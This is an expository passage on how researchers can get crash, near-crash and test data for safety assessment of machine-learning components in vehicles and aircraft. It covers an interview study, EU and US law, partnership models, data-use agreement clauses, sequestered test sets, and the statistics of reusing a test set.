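Several of these methods depend on recordings of a component's failures, which companies rarely share. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who work on autonomous vehicles, each at a different organisation, for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025). Six came from the established car industry and six from specialised autonomous-driving organisations, one of which was a university. In video interviews of 50 to 90 minutes during 2023, the researchers asked how they handled data from crashes and near-crashes, what they thought about sharing it, and how they would prefer to work. Two of the researchers then sorted the transcripts into themes.

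The study identifies two main barriers to sharing data. First, crash and near-crash datasets contain knowledge about how a company builds and improves its vehicles, and they take a lot of work to assemble. Sharing them is contentious even inside a company. Second, interviewees saw knowledge about safety as private property that gives their company a competitive advantage.

### How recordings reveal a company's engineering

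Crash and near-crash datasets can reveal what a company's engineers are looking for, because the engineers choose what goes into them. Recordings of ordinary streets reveal little. Interviewees described setting vehicles remotely to send back particular scenes, such as overtaking in a tunnel. A competitor who received those clips could guess that the engineers were worried about tunnels. One interviewee's team searched its recordings for people lying on the road, having realised that motorcyclists usually end up there after a serious collision, and other companies might not have thought to do the same.

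Labels and file formats can also reveal which objects a network has to recognise and how the company's tools sort events, and the recordings can show how the sensors work. Another interviewee said much of the data came from prototypes that the company had never put into production and did not want to make public.

The most sensitive information concerns failures. An interviewee who managed labelling described going through every picture the model had got wrong, working out why, adding more pictures of that situation to the training set, and testing again. A dataset built this way is partly a record of past weaknesses. Suppose a third of the runway camera's training pictures showed wet runways in low sun, although those conditions applied to only 1% of landings in the earlier example. A competitor could reasonably infer that the network had performed poorly in those conditions.

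It is unclear how much a competitor could learn from a company's data. Sandhaus and colleagues recorded what people feared, but did not try to reconstruct a company's system from its data. Recordings and labels do not contain a network's weights. But a safety assessor most needs the choice of scenes and the record of failures, which also reveal the most to a competitor.

### Incentives and practical obstacles

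All the interviewees thought sharing data would be useful. One called it "crazy" that so many autonomous cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. The interviewees also thought companies could overcome the practical obstacles. Most of their companies already blurred faces, and companies could reduce the volume of data, for instance by summarising it or processing it inside the vehicle.

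Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that companies withhold data more because they lack an incentive to share it than because sharing is difficult in practice. A company that publishes a good near-crash dataset bears the cost and the risk of exposure while much of the benefit goes to its competitors, and better file-sharing software would not change that.

The conclusion is plausible, but twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are. The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts, because companies' secrecy made open recruitment difficult, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured people more willing to talk. The sample is Western, and the interviews took place at a difficult time for the industry, soon after the closure of Argo AI and in a year of layoffs at Waymo. Most interviewees were engineers or researchers, and a company's lawyers, who may have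 to approve a release, might take privacy law more seriously.

Secrecy is only part of the reason researchers lack data. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, agree that industrial reliability data are often proprietary and sensitive. They also write that developers often put accuracy and speed ahead of reliability, and that universities often lack comparable facilities to run their own tests. Some of the data an assessor wants may therefore not exist.

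### What anonymisation would solve

Privacy is the reason for withholding data that anonymisation addresses most directly. Video from a car shows faces and number plates, and software can blur both. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may sometimes be an "excuse" for not sharing.

Voice recordings are harder to anonymise. A system that transcribes air traffic controllers' speech has to cope with their accents and voices, so disguising the voices would change the input on which an assessor wants to test it. The law can also protect the recordings themselves. After an aircraft accident, the US National Transportation Safety Board may publish relevant parts of the cockpit voice recorder transcript, but not the recording.

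Anonymisation can also make data less useful for a safety assessment. Blurred faces may affect a pedestrian detector, and removing times and locations prevents checks such as the one on the sun's height.

The other reasons would remain even if nobody in the data were identifiable:

- *Cost.* One interviewee's company stopped outsourcing its labelling and built up an American team of 600 to 700 people. Anonymising the data would add to the expense.
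- *Liability.* In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a penalty of $1.5 million. Blurring the victim's face would not have hidden what the car did. Few companies operate robotaxis, so the street or the arrangement of the cameras could identify the operator.
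- *Contracts.* A company may hold data that it has no right to pass on. Some interviewees' business partners, such as carmakers, advised them to hold on to data whose value was not yet clear. EASA's public report on the MLEAP project omits details for a similar reason, since the project had confidentiality terms.
- *Export control and security.* American law can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign student on an American campus as an export. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force drone project as a company's subcontractor and gave a Chinese and an Iranian student access to its data. A jury convicted him in 2008, he received a four-year prison sentence, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Roth* (2011). Removing people's names would not have helped, because the law controlled the technical content. Ordinary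 runway pictures are unlikely to raise this problem, but pictures from a military aircraft's infrared camera might.

Companies would also still worry about revealing their engineering, because anonymisation removes information about people, while competitors are interested in the choice of scenes, the labels and the sensors.

### How good is the companies' case?

The companies' best argument is that they would have less reason to pay hundreds of people to find and label dangerous scenes if competitors could use the results for free. A duty to publish every near-crash could also encourage companies to record fewer of them. And a company that discloses its failures may look less safe than competitors that hide theirs, even if it is safer.

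The argument for withholding data is weaker when several companies already have similar data, such as recordings of the same streets in the Bay Area. Companies may also overestimate the value of what they hold. Different interviewees claimed an advantage in collecting, labelling, anonymising or simulating data, but they accepted that no company led in everything. None reported using outside crash or near-crash data to design vehicles, so they had little experience of what a competitor's data would be worth to them.

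The argument against withholding safety data is that they should be a public good. Economists use the term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. Safety data meet only the first condition, since companies routinely keep them private. The argument is therefore a moral one. Companies test their vehicles on public roads, and people who never agreed to take part could die from a fault that another company has already found.

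Sandhaus and colleagues offer two precedents. Volvo let other carmakers use its patented seat belt, and aviation has systems for reporting incidents without punishment, which help competitors learn from each other's incidents. Neither is a close match. A seat belt works in any car, but one neural network's mistake may reveal little about another. Airlines mostly fly aircraft that other companies designed, so an incident report need not reveal an airline's own technology, whereas developers of autonomous vehicles compete on the technology their data describe.

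Much of the companies' case for withholding data concerns competitors, but an independent assessor is not a competitor and can examine failures under a contract that forbids passing them on. Several interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academics, which would improve their company's reputation with less competitive risk. Public safety justifies this kind of access. It also supports publishing descriptions of dangerous scenes, such as a motorcyclist lying on the road, though not a company's entire archive. Other developers can test their own systems on these descriptions without seeing how the first company's network responded.

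### What the law can compel

None of the three main laws in Europe and the United States gives academic researchers a general right to a company's training or test data.

| Law | Who must provide data | Who receives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authorities | Documentation, and training, validation and test datasets |
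| EU Data Act | Companies that hold data from connected products | The product's user, or a third party that the user chooses | Data that the product generates in use |
| US Standing General Order 2021-01 | 106 named manufacturers and operators | NHTSA, which publishes a redacted version | Written reports of certain crashes |

#### The AI Act

Article 74 is the only one of the three that gives access to development datasets. It lets market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale comply with the law, demand full access to the datasets used to develop a high-risk system, as far as their task requires. They can use a remote connection where appropriate. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and if tests and checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient.

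The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product with an AI safety component. Once the high-risk requirements apply to medical devices in August 2028, an authority could ask for the recordings used to train such a robot. It might hire a university laboratory to examine them, but the Act's confidentiality rules would also bind the laboratory, so it could not freely publish its findings.

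Article 74 does not cover the runway camera, because the AI Act leaves aircraft, cars and trains to their own legislation. EASA gets its evidence through certification instead. Car regulators may soon receive more evidence. In June 2026, countries including the United States, China and Japan voted for a global regulation on automated driving. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the draft included requirements for manufacturers to submit a safety case and for monitoring after deployment. None of the provisions NHTSA lists concerns access for researchers.

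Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from very large online platforms to study the risks those platforms create for society. The EU's AI Act gives researchers no equivalent right for safety-critical systems.

#### The Data Act

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives rights to the users of connected products, including cars, aircraft and medical devices. A user can be a company, so an airline could ask for the data its aircraft generate and have them passed to a university. If the university is a non-profit research organisation, the company holding the data can charge it no more than the cost of making them available.

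This route could work for a researcher with a cooperative airline, but it has limits. The right covers raw and pre-processed data that the company can readily obtain, so it does not help if the camera deletes each picture after use. It does not cover pictures from the developer's own test flights or information the company derived through substantial further work, which probably includes most labels. Data protection law still applies to recordings that show other people. The company can insist on measures to protect trade secrets, and in exceptional cases it can refuse access if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely. The researcher might get pictures of thousands of real landings, but would have to label them and would not learn which pictures the developer used for training.

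The Data Act, as adopted in 2023, lets public bodies demand data from companies in cases of exceptional need, such as a public emergency. The public bodies can then share the data with non-profit researchers for purposes compatible with the original request. A routine safety assessment would probably not qualify as an exceptional need.

#### Crash reporting in the United States

NHTSA's Standing General Order covers two kinds of vehicle: those with an automated driving system, which does all the driving within its operating conditions, and those with Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays attentive. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe the current terms, in force since June 2025. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets one of these conditions:

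| Crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | Monthly | No report |

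The previous version required reports of the most serious crashes within one day and covered Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the removal of the towing requirement and argues that the government should strengthen the programme. NHTSA replies that it rarely followed up the kinds of report it dropped. It is now preparing a rule to add the reporting requirements to its regulations.

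Between June and December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 assistance. By July 2026, NHTSA's contact with companies under the new terms had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The order therefore helps the regulator find defects, and it also shows why a company might worry about the consequences of reporting its data.

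Anyone can download the published reports, but they are written summaries, not sensor recordings, and NHTSA removes personal data and information that companies claim as confidential business information. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the agency cannot release this material even to state governments, although it limits what companies can claim as confidential. NHTSA also declined to require companies to report near-misses or the total distance driven, because of the extra work for them. It says that research is not the order's primary goal, but that it will consider ways to make the data easier for the public to review.

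Without the distance driven, nobody can calculate a crash rate. The 517 crashes would mean about one every 10,000 miles if the vehicles had driven 5 million miles, but about one every million miles if they had driven 500 million. NHTSA acknowledges that it did not design the programme to compare technologies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

State records can fill part of this gap. Zheng and colleagues describe studies that used public data from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to model how often autonomous test vehicles returned control to the driver, in one case taking mileage into account. Such records help researchers study reliability across a fleet, but they contain no images for testing a learned component. To get images, a researcher still needs the cooperation of the company or of someone who uses its product.

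## What forms do data partnerships take?

Data partnerships between researchers and companies range from a single doctoral student working at a company to a programme with dozens of partners. The table compares six common forms by who holds the data, who may see it, who pays, and what may be published. These are typical terms, and individual contracts vary.

| Form | Who holds the data | Who may see it | Who pays | What may be published |
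|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial doctorate or placement | The company | The student, and supervisors if the company agrees | The company, often with a public grant | Papers that the company has cleared |
| Bilateral contract | The company, the university or both | People covered by the contract | Usually the company | Results, after the company's review |
| Multi-company consortium | Each company holds its own | Project teams, under a joint agreement | Companies and governments | Methods and software, rarely the companies' data |
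| Project led by a public authority | A contractor or custodian | The contractor, or researchers whom the custodian approves | Taxpayers, sometimes with fees for users | Results without personal or confidential details |
| Shared data space | The owner | Anyone whose request the owner approves | The owner, often with public project money | A description of the data, and results as the contract allows |
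| Public release | Anyone who downloads it | Anyone | The owner or its funder | Whatever the licence permits |

### One student or one contract

In an industrial doctorate, a student usually works for a company while studying for the degree. The student can use the company's recordings at work, so the company does not have to send them to a university. In Sweden, Mälardalen University's SafeAI project has an industrial doctoral student, Joakim Lindén, and the aircraft maker Saab as its industrial partner. The project concentrates on datasets because much of a network's robustness comes from its training data, while most research goes into network design. Its papers include one from 2021 on curating datasets for visual runway detection, almost exactly the runway camera's task. The drawback is that only one person sees the data, and readers of the papers usually can't check the results against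 it.

Under a bilateral contract, a company works with one or two universities on a defined project. One such project measured how often human ride-hail drivers crash in San Francisco, so that the robotaxi company Cruise could compare its vehicles with them. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, 2023) explains why public data were not enough. National crash records show the type of road on which each crash happened, but mileage records do not show how far people drove on each type. The crash records also include only crashes reported to the police.

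The Michigan institute worked on a study with Cruise, General Motors (Cruise's parent company) and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. According to Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, the study covered 5.6 million miles that human drivers drove between 2016 and 2018. Maven, a General Motors subsidiary, owned the larger of the two fleets and part of the smaller one, and drivers owned the remaining cars. General Motors and Cruise supported the study, which the Michigan researchers published as a white paper.

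The smaller fleet had more precise instruments, and some cars were in both studies. Comparing the two sets of records for these cars showed how many crashes each method missed. Suppose the precise instruments found 20 crashes in the shared cars and the other method found only 10 of them. The team would then roughly double the other method's count for the rest of the larger fleet. Cruise built the statistical model that combined the two sets of records, and the result was one crash every 15,414 miles.

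Cruise also made its own estimate of the rate of crashes with a meaningful risk of injury. It counted 66, or one every 85,027 miles. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one every 67,000 miles to one every 110,000.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out two possible errors. The team may have counted some crashes twice because details in the two datasets did not match exactly. It also had a "high confidence" crash rate for a small part of San Francisco, but used a different, higher rate for the whole city. Both errors would make human drivers look worse compared with Cruise's robotaxis.

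Cruise had a commercial interest in the result, helped pay for the study and supplied the model. The figure may still be correct, but only someone with the original records can check whether two entries describe the same crash. A contract for this kind of study should therefore let a researcher independent of the company repeat the matching.

### DEEL and Confiance.ai

In a consortium, several companies and research organisations sign a joint agreement and work on shared problems. DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), the programme behind the 2021 white paper on certification, is the best-documented example for transport. It is based in Toulouse, France, and Quebec, Canada.

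The main organisations on the French side are IRT Saint Exupéry, a technological research institute, and ANITI, Toulouse's artificial intelligence institute. The aerospace research consortium CRIAQ and Université Laval's Institute Intelligence and Data lead the Quebec side, with help from IVADO, a Montreal data science organisation. IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project* dates the idea to September 2017 and the start of work to September 2018 in France and May 2019 in Quebec. IVADO's *AI and critical systems in aerospace, transport and mobility* (2022) gives 2020 as the start in Quebec. In January 2022, the organisations signed an agreement to make it easier for staff and students to move between the two sides.

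At its launch, the Quebec side had $7.5 million to spend over five years, according to Université Laval. Twenty research teams from five universities were to work with Thales Canada, CAE, Bombardier and Bell Textron Canada, the four companies that later worked with Tambon and colleagues on their review.

For the first phase as a whole, from 2018 to 2023, IRT Saint Exupéry reports a budget of 30 million euros and 27 partners, 15 of them industrial. The programme produced:

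- over 80 publications, 30% of them in conferences or journals with one of the two highest ratings;
- eight software libraries, six of them open source;
- more than 100 deliveries to the industrial partners.

Engineers from several companies work at the same site as the researchers, so a researcher who is unsure what a sensor reading means can ask someone from the company that recorded it. The wider programme involves more than 150 people. The companies contribute problems, and the researchers turn these into scientific questions and share results with the companies throughout the project.

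The open libraries implement several of the evaluation methods described earlier. Puncc calculates conformal prediction margins, Oodeel detects out-of-distribution inputs, and Xplique produces explanations of a network's output. A company can run all three on its own recordings without showing the recordings to anyone. This suits the companies but does little for an outside researcher who has the software but no data. The programme's page lists just one open dataset, LARD, which consists mostly of synthetic runway images. However, DEEL's stated aims were to build knowledge, transfer it to industry and publicise the scientific problems, and it never promised to open its partners' archives.

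The second phase began in January 2024 and will last four years. It extends the work to text and to combined text and images, and continues research on robustness, bias, reinforcement learning and fitting networks onto small onboard computers.

France ran a larger programme, Confiance.ai, alongside DEEL. It started in January 2021 with 45 million euros for four years, according to the French news site ActuIA. Nine companies, including Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales, founded it with four research organisations, including IRT Saint Exupéry. It later grew to nearly 50 partners.

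Companies appear to have contributed more directly to Confiance.ai's research than to DEEL's, judging by DEEL's published totals. Confiance.ai's partners supplied 11 initial use cases, each based on a real operational problem, along with the data, models and constraints that the teams needed. Renault, for example, wanted a machine-learning component to check the welds on vehicle frames. According to CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day*, Renault already knew the idea was feasible, but its quality managers were reluctant to use the system at stations where a person checked the welds. The programme's teams evaluated the system's robustness, explanations and monitoring.

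Safran made the opposite arrangement for its sensitive work. It installed the programme's software on one of its own servers, so that its engineers could apply the tools to internal problems without using a public cloud or sending data outside the company.

The programme was due to end in September 2024. By March 2024 it had published 120 documents and made more than 60 software components available, about half of which it had developed itself. The partners also announced a foundation to maintain and spread the methods after the programme ended. The plan concerned the methods and tools, so researchers would presumably still have to request data such as Renault's weld pictures from the company itself.

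### Projects led by public authorities

A regulator can pay contractors to study industrial data and then publish whatever is not confidential, as EASA did with MLEAP. A public authority can also collect data and let many researchers use them. In the United States, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) recorded about 35 million miles of ordinary driving in six places over two years. The recordings include drivers' faces and routes to their homes, so the restrictions on access mainly protect the participants' privacy rather than trade secrets.

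The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute holds the data. At first, every researcher had to sign the same agreement, which was cumbersome for simple requests. TRB's *SHRP 2 Safety Data, Update 7*, from the Transportation Research Board, introduces four licences to replace it:

- Researchers can receive a copy of data that the study's website displays but does not let them download.
- They can receive original recordings that do not identify anyone, typically for two years.
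- They can view identifying material, such as face video, in a secure facility at Virginia Tech.
- They can have an algorithm run on the database without visiting the facility, an arrangement in which the custodian carries out the analysis for them.

The price of access depends on the work involved. TRB's *How do I get access to the Safety Data?* states that the website is free and that a copy of the data shown on it costs little or nothing, while researchers pay for the labour of preparing other extracts and for analysis in the secure facility. *Examples of ITS/FOT data storage and access being utilized successfully*, a page on the European website Connected Automated Driving, reports 174 active licences and 20 to 30 requests a month two years after the data became available.

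The custodian also has to enforce the rules. TRB reports that registered users tried a couple of times to scrape data they were only allowed to view, after which the website changed what it displayed. The study's protocol requires the custodian to track every copy of the original data so that all copies can eventually be destroyed.

### A shared data space

In a shared data space, owners advertise their data in a common catalogue but keep the data on their own servers. Ortega (2025), in *Report on data sharing and integration with European data lakes*, describes how AITHENA, an EU-funded project on explainable AI for automated driving, joined such a space. Europe's main mobility data spaces deal with timetables, traffic flow and similar information for running transport services. A separate EU project, FAME, therefore built the Test Data Space for research recordings. It works in four steps:

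1. The owner publishes a description of the dataset and sets conditions for access.
2. A researcher finds the description and requests access through a web page.
3. Programs on the two sides, called connectors, exchange the terms of a partly automated contract.
4. If the owner approves, the researcher gets access through the connector.

AITHENA planned to list five datasets in its catalogue. Four were open or about to be, so the catalogue would link to them. The fifth, from Siemens, contains 78 gigabytes of lidar, radar and position data from the streets of Leuven in Belgium. Researchers would have to negotiate access to it, and Ortega gives its size and possible sensitivity as the reasons. Size is a weak reason, since 78 gigabytes would take less than two hours to download at 100 megabits a second.

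The project tested the process with videos of drivers and with its own version of nuScenes. The driver videos and the original nuScenes are available elsewhere, so the test showed that the mechanism works, but not that companies will use it to share recordings they would otherwise withhold. When Ortega reported in November 2025, AITHENA had ended, but Siemens still had to register as a provider, write its access conditions and connect a server. Connected Automated Driving's *Data Sharing* describes the Test Data Space as a demonstrator, and a 2026 call for research proposals on CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes it as a proof of concept.

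In a data space, the owner's control over its data both helps and hinders safety assessors. A company that can refuse each request has less to fear from listing a dataset, but it can also turn down the researchers most likely to find faults.

### Public release

An owner who publishes a dataset gives up most of this control, because nobody can recall the copies, but the licence can still restrict how people use them. The licence AITHENA chose for its open datasets requires users to credit the source, forbids commercial use and does not let them distribute altered versions. A university could measure a detector's failure rate on these datasets and publish it, but would need permission to share a version with corrected labels. A test laboratory that charges for assessments might not be able to use the data at all.

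### The clauses of a data-use agreement

Every form of data partnership except public release requires the parties to agree on terms. A data-use agreement is a contract that specifies who may see a dataset, for what purpose, and what may be published. Several organisations offer templates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access* (2025) covers access under the Data Act. Partners in EU-funded projects commonly use the DESCA model consortium agreement, and BayFOR's *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026) announces the latest version.

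The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American research institutions and federal agencies, has a short template that shows the main clauses. It is for one-way transfers from a provider to a recipient and has optional terms for data about people (FDP, 2024). A company that shared landing recordings would probably add terms on trade secrets.

*Purpose.* The recipient may use the data only for the project described in an attachment. If the attachment for the runway camera reads "measure the error in estimated runway corners", a researcher who wanted to test an out-of-distribution detector on the same pictures would need a written change signed by both institutions. A broader description, such as "assess the safety of camera-based landing", would cover both uses.

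*Storage.* The recipient must keep control of the data and protect them with suitable administrative, technical and physical measures. A second attachment can add special requirements. The parties should agree on these requirements before the researcher applies for funding, because a separate secure server may exceed the project's budget. The recipient may also have to reimburse the provider for preparing and transferring the data.

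The template lets the recipient's staff, students and agents use the data if they need it for the project, without naming each of them. People at other institutions may use the data only if the parties agree to this in a third attachment. A company could insist on a list of names instead, but the university would then have to amend the contract whenever a student joined. Either way, an outside reviewer who doubts a result cannot look at the pictures without the provider's written consent.

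The FDP template has no clause on models trained with the data. This is a serious gap for machine learning, since the parties could later disagree about whether a network's weights count as the provider's data. Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development* keeps the data confidential but allows the trained model to be published under an open-source licence.

Microsoft suggests further protections for sensitive data, such as combining records, replacing identifying details or limiting how many people inspect it. Limiting inspection would suit a safety assessment poorly, because an assessor needs to see the images on which the network failed. The agreement should also cover smaller outputs derived from the data, including corrected labels, lists of failures and the error margins from conformal prediction.

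FDP encourages recipients to publish. The provider gets 30 days to review a paper and 10 days to review an abstract, and can request a delay of up to 30 more days to protect proprietary information, so a paper can wait up to 60 days. A model clause from the National Academies requires researchers to send the sponsor a paper at least 45 days before they submit it. Researchers can plan around either limit, but they might miss a conference deadline if they finish late.

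The company's powers during the review matter more than the review's length. UIDP, an organisation that brings universities and companies together, sets out the companies' view that results may derive from confidential information and that a company may require such information to be deleted from a paper. Suppose the runway camera fails on 20% of pictures of wet runways in low sun. If the contract treats any figure calculated from the pictures as confidential, the company could have the paper's main finding removed. The parties can prevent this by agreeing in advance that, for instance, the pictures and the camera's specifications are confidential but failure rates are not. The researcher should also ask for permission to print a few example pictures, since the FDP template does not allow any data to be released without consent.

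*Ownership of results.* The FDP template lets the provider keep its rights in the data but does not specify who owns the results. The British government's *University and business collaboration agreements* offer several options. In the first three model agreements for one university and one company, the university owns the results and the company may use them. The second also lets the company ask to negotiate an exclusive licence, and the third lets it ask to negotiate for ownership. In the fourth, the company owns the results, but the university may use them for research and publish academic papers. A researcher can therefore give up ownership and still publish, provided the contract treats the two separately.

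When the FDP agreement ends, the recipient has to return or destroy the data as the attachment specifies. It may keep one copy if the law or its own policy requires it, if disposal is not feasible, or so that someone can verify the research. The original restrictions still apply to that copy.

Either party can also end the agreement early with 30 days' notice, without giving a reason. A company that disliked the first results could therefore stop the work before the researcher finished, even though it could not veto the paper.

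The template also provides the data "as is", with no guarantee of accuracy, so the researcher has to allow time to check the labels. The recipient bears most of the liability for damage from using or storing the data.

### Which choices matter most to a researcher

A researcher who wants to assess safety should negotiate hardest over the right to publish an unfavourable result. A 60-day publication delay does little harm, but letting the company delete findings can make the published record misleading, because readers will see the company's good results and won't know there were others.

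The FDP template leaves a blank space for a description of the data, which a company could fill with "10,000 runway pictures". The researcher also needs the time, place, weather and camera settings of each picture, which flight it came from, and whether the developer used it in training. Without these details, the researcher cannot report results by condition, count independent landings or establish that the test was fair. They are much easier to obtain before signing than a year later, when the company's engineer may have moved to another project.

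Early termination usually gets too little attention. The researcher could ask for the right to finish any analysis already begun, or for a rule that the company can end the agreement only if the university breaks it. It is also worth insisting on keeping the archival copy of the data, because without it the researcher cannot respond if the company later disputes a finding.

Ownership matters more if the project will produce a model or labelled dataset that others could use than if the researcher only wants to measure failure rates. In a consortium, the researcher may have little influence over these terms, because the partners have usually signed the agreement before the researcher arrives. A doctoral student in that position should find out who can approve a paper and how long approval takes before choosing a thesis topic.

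## Can outsiders test a component without receiving the data?

Most data-use agreements give researchers the recordings, which many companies refuse to do. Alternatively, the owner or a neutral custodian can keep the recordings while the outsider sends in a component, works on the premises, or receives only totals. Many of the best-documented cases involve medical images, because privacy law makes it hard for hospitals to share scans.

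### Sequestered test sets

The custodian of a sequestered test set keeps it secret, runs submitted components on it and returns only the scores to developers. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which three American societies in radiology and medical physics set up in 2020, makes about 80% of its scans public and sequesters the rest. Kinahan's *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness* reports that MIDRC had received 567,397 imaging studies by February 2025 and released 189,997 of them. The sequestered part was much smaller, at about 20,000 studies, when MIDRC (2023) reported its size.

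The two parts have to resemble each other, or a poor score might only reflect a different mix of patients. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (2023) describes how MIDRC sorts patients into groups that share the same hospital, type of scan, Covid status, race, age band, sex and ethnicity, and randomly sends about a fifth of each group to the sequestered part. All scans of one patient go to the same part. In a simulation with 5,000 patients, this method balanced most categories better than a simple random split, but it did not help with very small ones, such as the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients. A rare runway condition would cause the same problem.

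A developer submits a finished algorithm and specifies the task and the intended patients. MIDRC runs the algorithm on suitable cases in an isolated environment and reports to the developer and to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Matching the cases to the intended patients excludes many of the available cases. In *Task-Based Sampling of Patient Data for Rigorous Machine Learning/AI Performance Assessment* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2026), matching reduced more than 4,000 patients to 870 when each category could deviate from the target population by up to 10%, and to 542 when the limit was 5%.

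MIDRC has also used hidden cases in competitions. In one, nine algorithms estimated the severity of lung disease in Covid patients from 814 chest X-rays. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best scored 0.885 on a scale of agreement with radiologists, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. About a quarter of the X-rays showed no lung disease, and without them the winner's score fell to 0.851. MIDRC had held these cases back for the competition, separately from its reserve for the FDA, and later published them, so nobody can use them as a secret test again.

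The way MIDRC is run may change. Its federal funder was looking for organisations that could support the repository's operations, with replies due in June 2026, according to a procurement notice on G2Xchange.

In July 2026, NIST, the American standards institute, launched a more general service (NIST, 2026). Data owners from any field submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and NIST runs other people's models on the data and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests. An airline could offer landing recordings, but NIST will accept very few new tests in the first phase.

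### A sequestered test of the runway finder

Suppose a national test laboratory acts as custodian for the runway camera.

1. *Requirement.* The developer, the aviation authority and the laboratory agree on what counts as a failure, for instance a position error of more than 10 metres during the final approach. Because this camera only advises the pilot, they allow it to fail on up to 3% of landings within its ODD. They also fix the number of test landings, the statistical method and the number of attempts.

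2. *Recordings.* Airlines that have never supplied the developer send recordings to the laboratory. Several people label each one independently. The developer provides a list of the runways in its training data so that the laboratory can report results for unfamiliar runways separately.

3. *Sample.* The laboratory draws 10,000 landings in which conditions occur as often as they do in service. It publishes the sampling procedure but not the landings.

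4. *Practice.* The developer tries out the submission system on a few spare recordings, since a wrong file format could otherwise look like a failure to find the runway. MIDRC's competition had 12 practice cases.

5. *Submission.* The developer packs the network into a container, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The laboratory records the container's digital fingerprint, which lets the authority check later that the same version goes into the aircraft.

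6. *Run.* The laboratory runs the container on a computer like the aircraft's own. The machine has no network connection, so a dishonest program could not send the pictures to its developer.

7. *Score.* The camera fails on 120 landings, or 1.2%. The error margin is 1.4 percentage points, so the laboratory can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 2.6%. The camera passes.

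8. *Report.* The laboratory sends the result to the developer and the authority at the same time, which prevents the developer from quietly dropping a bad one. The report also gives results by condition. If 15 of the 100 landings on wet runways in low sun failed, the authority would want to know, even though the margin for so few landings is almost 14 points.

A stricter limit, such as 1 in 10,000, would need a larger test, as the zero-failure rule shows.

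### The cost of using a test set again

The 1.4 points come from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true failure rate is. For one component and *n* independent cases, the probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2*nε*²). If the laboratory tests *m* components, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most *m* times as large. Setting this equal to the permitted error probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives

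*ε* = √( ln(2*m*/*δ*) / 2*n* )

With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 points for one component and 2.0 for 100. Reuse is therefore cheap, provided that the developers fixed all 100 components before seeing any scores. (Hoeffding's inequality is cautious when failures are rare. For 120 failures in 10,000 landings, an exact calculation puts the upper limit at about 1.4% for one component and 1.6% for 100.)

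The calculation is no longer valid if a developer changes the component in response to its score, because the new component then depends on the test cases. In an extreme example, suppose the component has to recognise closed runways, and half of the 10,000 pictures show one. A developer submits 101 components that answer arbitrarily but always give the same answer to the same picture. Their true accuracy is 50%, and their scores will mostly fall within a percentage point of that by chance. The developer never sees a picture but learns a little about the labels from each score. If the developer reverses the answers of the components that scored below 50% and combines all 101 by majority vote, the combination will score about 53% on this test set but still only 50% on new pictures. With 1,001 components, it would score about 60% on the test set.

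Honest developers do something similar unintentionally when they keep only the changes that raise the score. To guarantee a margin, the laboratory has to allow for every component that the developer might have submitted. An exact score on 10,000 cases has 10,001 possible values, so the first score could lead to 10,001 different second components, and each of those could lead to 10,001 different third components. If the laboratory reports only pass or fail, each component can lead to only two others. Putting these counts into the formula as *m* gives the following margins, in percentage points.

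| Submissions | Fixed in advance | Adapted to pass or fail results | Adapted to exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 21 |

The last two columns are worst cases, and most developers would overfit far less. Still, the custodian can't tell from the scores alone how much of an improvement is real.

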